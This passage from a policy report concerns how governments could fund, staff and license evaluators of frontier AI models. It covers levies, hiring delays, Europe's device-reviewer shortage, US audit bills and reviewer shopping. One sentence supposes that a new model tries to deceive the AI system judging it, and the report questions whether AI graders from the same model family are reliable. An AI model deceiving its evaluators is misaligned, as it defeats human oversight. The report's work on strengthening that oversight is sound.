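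Tax money avoids these problems but exposes the office to political pressure. CAISI takes no fees from developers, yet it has lost two directors in a year and stopped publishing its reports. A fixed levy might make CAISI more independent of the White House. Taxes should still pay for work that no developer has a reason to fund, such as testing models from foreign developers who would never pay an American fee.

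None of these sources provides evaluators quickly when many models arrive at once, so the office needs savings. The FDA must hold at least ten weeks of operating costs in reserve, which would be about $16 million for an $84 million office. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a firm to pay for a review by an outside expert, and it can appoint the expert itself. An AI office could use the same power in unexpected cases, such as after a serious jailbreak, without spending its own budget.

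Small developers need a discount, and the FDA offers several that could serve as examples. A small medical device company pays a quarter of the standard application fee, $159,183 instead of $636,732, according to RAPS. Small generic drug makers pay about a tenth of what large ones pay in annual fees. The office should base the discount on the size of the whole corporate group, or a large developer could get it by submitting its models through a small subsidiary.

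The most practical way to fund evaluators is probably to combine a compulsory levy on large developers, a modest fee for each review with a discount for small firms, and some tax money. All of it should go into one fund that pays evaluators regardless of their conclusions. A developer's payment would then not affect who tests its model.

### Why money doesn't buy evaluators at once

Government budgets lag behind the technology. The White House prepared its $27 million request for fiscal 2027 before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the models that made hacking ability an urgent concern in Washington. It can next ask for more through the regular budget process in its request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

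Once it has funding, the office has to compete for staff. Most federal salaries are capped at $195,200, and total pay with bonuses can't normally exceed $250,600. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which can cost them more than the lower salary. The government can waive some hiring steps for AI specialists until 2028, but this only helps it hire people who already want the job.

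Hiring is slow even for an agency that has the money and hires every year. The fee agreement that began in fiscal 2023 paid for 352 new posts at the FDA. The agency filled 151 of them in the first year and 100 in the second, before the freeze.

New evaluators can't do all of the work straight away. Security clearances often take months, and evaluators can't work on the classified tests without one. Experienced staff also have to train the recruits, which takes time away from reviews. Secure computing takes even longer to set up. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, construction of the secure facility would start only after a year, with full capacity after 18 months or more.

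Suppose the hypothetical office received money for a second team in January, then spent six months recruiting, six months waiting for clearances and three months on training. The second team would start work 15 months after the money arrived. In the meantime, the first team would have to handle about 12 new models alone. If the recruits could run unclassified tests while waiting for clearances, the second team could start part of the work six months sooner.

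Agencies can fill some of the gap with temporary staff from universities and nonprofits. The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve of technical experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. The reserve would bring in people who would never work full time for a federal salary. But many of the best candidates work for the developers whose models need testing, and an engineer from one company shouldn't see a rival's unreleased model. The office could have these reservists write tests and build software, and leave the reviews to staff with no other employer.

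## Adding reviewers outside the national agency

The hypothetical office would need 15 months to hire, clear and train a second team. It could also license private firms to do reviews, accept another government's findings, or automate part of the testing. All of these take preparation, and Europe had problems when a law made private review compulsory before enough reviewers were ready.

### Europe's shortage of medical device reviewers

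In the European Union, a manufacturer can't sell a pacemaker or a hip implant without a certificate from a notified body. This is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national government has authorised to check devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Under the old rules, some of these bodies were careless. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body certified its quality controls. In 2012, undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same flaws as one that its maker had recalled, and found a notified body willing to certify it.

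The EU responded with a stricter law, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which required more clinical evidence for many devices and made every notified body apply again for permission to work. Applications opened in November 2017, and the first approval came 14 months later. When the law began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, governments had approved about 20 bodies, compared with more than 50 under the old rules.

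Certificates from the old system were valid until May 2024 at the latest. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new law and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. A certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months. At that pace, notified bodies would have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, but more than 21,000 old certificates would expire between January 2023 and May 2024. Manufacturers were partly to blame for the shortfall, since many applied late or sent in incomplete files.

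In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply by May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by September 2024, so it couldn't simply put off the work again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader reform. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would check each device at intervals based on its risk.

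The EU made each review longer while reducing the number of reviewers, and it set the deadline before it knew how many reviewers there would be. This may have harmed patients in two ways, since some manufacturers withdrew devices and others can keep selling theirs until 2028 under certificates that the EU considered too weak in 2017.

### What American laws ask of private reviewers

American states have begun to pass laws on private AI reviewers, and Congress is considering one. None of these measures gives a private reviewer the power that Europe's notified bodies have to keep a device off the market by refusing a certificate.

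| Measure | What it requires | When it starts | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit of each large developer | January 2028 | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | State criteria for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs), which developers need not use | Criteria due by January 2028 | Nobody |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | Probably July 2027 | Nobody |
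| Federal FRONTIER Act (not passed) | An IVO's report on each of the largest developers at least every six months | A year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a licence | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators working inside the company | No legal deadline | Nobody outside the company |

Illinois has the only binding audit requirement. It applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors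 to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

An auditor could do all of this without testing a model, and the yearly audit doesn't have to happen near a launch. The law will therefore produce more evidence about companies but add little capacity for reviews before release. It may reduce that capacity if the auditors would otherwise have been testing models.

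California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. The agency might not approve any IVOs until after Illinois's audits have begun, but this won't delay those audits because Illinois doesn't require its auditors to have a licence. California developers don't have to use IVOs, though an audit that follows the state's standards would count as relevant evidence if someone sued over harm from a model. Kalkar and colleagues note that a companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

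Connecticut offers companies a similar incentive. Those that pass can use the result to support their case in a civil lawsuit, and the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations for the pilot, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs, describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts verify them. BABL AI gives a starting date of 1 July 2027, but this date comes from an earlier version of the provisions, which the legislature has since replaced with very similar ones.

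The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go furthest. It would require a developer to have an IVO if the developer had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards kept catastrophic risk acceptably low, including the risk from models used only inside the company. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

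The Secretary could then suspend the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill would also override state rules on outside audits, including those in Illinois. The bill may not pass soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor by 17 September.

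### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement. Such evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, where they can inspect live systems, question staff and read internal documents. Charnock and colleagues want them to stay continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter and report unresolved dangers to the company's board. Their proposal would later let evaluators report the most serious cases to the government.

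Embedded evaluators could also speed up reviews before release, because they would already know the developer's software and have access contracts in place. If this cut the average review at the hypothetical office from four weeks to three, the average total time per model, including the wait for review to begin, would fall from 17.3 weeks to 7.1 at ten models a year. The office would have to be willing to use the embedded evaluators' work, and the developer would have to let them share it.

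These promises don't give a government evaluation capacity it can plan around. METR's three weeks at Anthropic and the later investigation at OpenAI were both small, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over what the evaluators may publish have already begun. Evaluators who spend years beside the same engineers may also become reluctant to embarrass them. For this reason, nuclear regulators limit how long an inspector may stay at one plant, and an AI office could do the same.

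### Whether enough evaluators will exist in 2028

Nobody has counted the people qualified to do this work. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and overlapping heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. Demand is easier to estimate, though the staffing figures in the next table are guesses.

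| Work | Developers | Full-time evaluators for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's yearly audits | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| FRONTIER Act assessments, if it passes | 6 | 8 | 48 |

Without the federal bill, 28 people would be needed in 2028, or 56 if the guesses are too low by half. Illinois will probably find enough auditors, because both numbers are small and much of an Illinois audit consists of checking records and procedures, which accounting and consulting firms already know how to do. It is much less certain that these auditors will know enough about frontier models to challenge a developer's account of its own tests.

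The federal bill would raise the total to 76, about three-quarters the size of AISI's technical staff. AISI needed government money and several years to assemble that many people. Conflict-of-interest rules would make recruitment harder, because many of the best candidates have worked for a developer and still own its shares. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring such people from evaluating that developer.

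The bill sensibly protects against a shortage like Europe's. Its six-monthly assessments become compulsory only one year after the Commerce Department licenses an IVO with room for a client. Suppose Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027. The licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first licence took another 14 months, as in Europe, the assessments would become compulsory in about August 2029, giving evaluators more than two and a half years to prepare.

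But one IVO with room for one client would start the countdown for every developer. It would be safer to wait until the licensed IVOs could together serve all the developers that needed one. The bill already orders the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether IVOs can meet demand, and Congress could tie the start date to that finding. The bill also requires a separate yearly compliance audit, which would begin a year after enactment no matter how few auditors there were.

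### How drug agencies use each other's work

Under reliance, a regulator gives another country's review significant weight but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. Singapore's drug agency aims to complete a full review in 270 working days. If at least two of the foreign agencies it trusts have approved the drug, the company can ask for a verification review, which has a target of 60 working days. Singapore's reviewers read the foreign agency's assessment and concentrate on what might be different in Singapore. Britain has had a similar route since January 2024. It takes 60 or 110 days, depending on the case, compared with a legal limit of 210 days for a full review.

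Agencies can also divide the work while a drug is still under review. Under the FDA's Project Orbis, which began in 2019, companies submit a cancer drug to several countries at about the same time, and the countries' reviewers discuss it during the review. American and European regulators accept each other's factory inspections, which frees inspectors to visit factories elsewhere.

When one agency relies on another's review, it can repeat the other's mistakes. Germany and Britain both allowed thalidomide, so an FDA that relied on them would have approved it. Frances Kelsey could stop the drug because she judged the data herself. A regulator that relies on others should still look closely at whatever would do the most damage if the first reviewer was wrong.

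The gain for AI could be large. Suppose a second country has an office identical to the invented one, and developers submit the same ten models a year to both. If each office reviews all ten, a verdict takes 17.3 weeks on average. If each reviews five and accepts the other's verdict on the rest, the average falls to 6.5 weeks. More cautiously, each office could spend about a week checking every verdict it receives. The country that reviewed a model would then have its verdict after about 7 weeks and the other country after about 11, and two teams would have looked at every model.

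For this to work, both countries have to be deciding about the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, even if the developer has updated it in the meantime. The second office also needs the full results, not just a summary, and these are difficult to share if the first office did part of its work in a classified setting. The two governments may worry about different risks, and a British reviewer could not use an American verdict on hacking to assess biological risks.

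So far, governments have mostly shared the testing itself. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024. The international network of AI safety institutes has published three larger joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each of these exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Joint exercises therefore bring in languages and test ideas that the larger institutes lack, but they don't necessarily give the smaller ones the means to check results themselves.

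### When Washington asked to go first

This cooperation came under strain in September 2026, when the White House asked that new American models be tested in the United States before AISI saw them. Kelly reported that one official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies".

Testing in sequence loses most of the time that shared work could save. If both offices are free and each needs four weeks, they finish in four weeks by working at the same time, or in eight if one has to wait for the other. Developers don't have to wait for AISI, so in practice a late start leaves it testing a model that the public is already using. The policy also kept out AISI's team, which is several times the size of its American counterpart's.

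The administration reportedly dropped its objection within weeks, so the direct damage was probably small. But a planner can no longer assume that a foreign partner will be available for the next launch. A written agreement could help if it specified which models the partners share, the day each gets access, and what they do if one government objects. Even then, either government could withdraw, so an office should keep enough staff to review the most dangerous models alone.

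### Running tests and judging the results

Machines already run most of the tests in an AI review. Software can send a model thousands of requests overnight, retry failed attempts and grade answers to questions that have a definite solution. Other AI models can write new test questions, act as attackers and read the transcripts. People still have to decide whether the test measured the right thing, whether a failure came from the model or from faulty software, and whether the results justify a hold.

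Suppose that an average review at the invented office takes four weeks, two to run tests and two to judge the results. If machines ran the tests ten times as fast, the average review would take 2.2 weeks. With ten models a year, the average total time, including the wait for a review to start, would fall from 17.3 weeks to 3.8. But faster testing usually produces more results, and if the evaluators needed an extra week to judge them, the total would be 8.3 weeks. Even with much faster machines, the average review would take at least the two weeks needed for judgment.

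AI graders can reduce the number of transcripts that evaluators have to read. Suppose a test produces 10,000 transcripts, ten of them dangerous, and a grader correctly classifies 99% of the dangerous ones and 99% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 110 transcripts, including nearly all of the ten, and an evaluator could read those in a day or two. The dangerous transcripts that the grader misses are harder to find. An evaluator who read 300 of the unflagged transcripts and found nothing could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or nearly 100, were dangerous. The office can measure the misses better by planting known dangerous transcripts, though these will resemble dangers that somebody has already thought of.

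Automated analysis can also make a reviewer dependent on the developer. METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. McNerney's office. That is more than IFP's estimate of the annual cost of a technical employee. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the model used for the analysis was from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A model might miss a related model's failings or share its blind spots. An office should pay for its own computing and use another developer's model to review at least part of the evidence.

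### Testing whether AI can judge results

The AI agents that analysed the evidence at OpenAI were often unreliable, but that was a single case. An office could find out more by giving AI systems the evidence from its completed reviews, including some with known mistakes, and comparing their conclusions with the evaluators'.

Suppose an AI system judged whether each of 100 findings from past reviews was serious enough to justify a hold, and agreed with the evaluators on 60. Coin tosses would agree on about 50. The 95% confidence interval for the system's agreement rate is about 50% to 70%, so the system might be little better than chance.

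The office should also have a second evaluator judge the same findings, because people also disagree with each other. If the two evaluators agreed on only 75 of them, a score of 60 would not be as poor as it looks.

Until an AI system scores well on past reviews, the office should use it only to find things for people to examine and leave every verdict to them. A good score could still mislead the office, because a new model might try to deceive the AI system judging it in a way that no earlier model had, so people should keep checking the verdicts on the most dangerous models.

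### Keeping weak reviewers out

A government that licenses private reviewers has to check their work. It usually starts with accreditation, in which an official body certifies that a reviewer is competent. Kalkar and colleagues would accredit each organisation only for particular kinds of work, so a firm approved to assess classroom tutoring software couldn't assess hacking. Each organisation's staff would take proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, where an examiner may receive a made-up case without knowing it. Reviewers also couldn't sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

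Strict accreditation can cause a shortage of reviewers, as it did in Europe, and there are no settled standards yet for what an AI evaluator must know. An office could begin by licensing firms for the tests it can already check well, and add requirements as methods improve. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation in tiers, along with a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees American accounting firms.

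Accreditation shows that a reviewer can do good work, but the office has to repeat some reviews to learn whether the reviewer does. Suppose a private firm carries out ten reviews a year, three of them faulty. If the office repeats two at random each year, it has a 53% chance of repeating at least one faulty review in the first year and a 78% chance within two years. It could improve those odds by also repeating reviews of the most dangerous models and any that have drawn a credible complaint.

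Repeating reviews also uses the office's own staff efficiently. The invented office's one team can finish 13 reviews a year. If it spent the year repeating one in five private reviews, it could oversee 65. No developer would be waiting for the repeats, so the team could work at full capacity without causing a queue. But a repeat may find a dangerous flaw months after launch, so this approach suits hosted models much better than published weights.

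The office also has to stop developers from shopping for a lenient reviewer. This is a problem even if all the reviewers are honest. Suppose there are five, and each has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw. A developer that has to accept the first verdict has a 30% chance of getting the flawed model cleared. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent and the developer can keep trying until one of the five clears the model, that chance rises to 83%.

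The Illinois law, the California law and the FRONTIER Act all let a developer choose its own reviewer, but they forbid payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act would also have the Commerce Department revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored the IVO's warning about the problem. That would give IVOs a reason to be careful, though the bill would also shield them from nearly all lawsuits.

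It would be better for the office to assign reviewers at random from those qualified for the job, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Where a law lets developers choose their own reviewers, the office could at least make them register each one before work begins. If a developer then changed reviewers, the first reviewer would send its unfinished findings to the office and the new reviewer.
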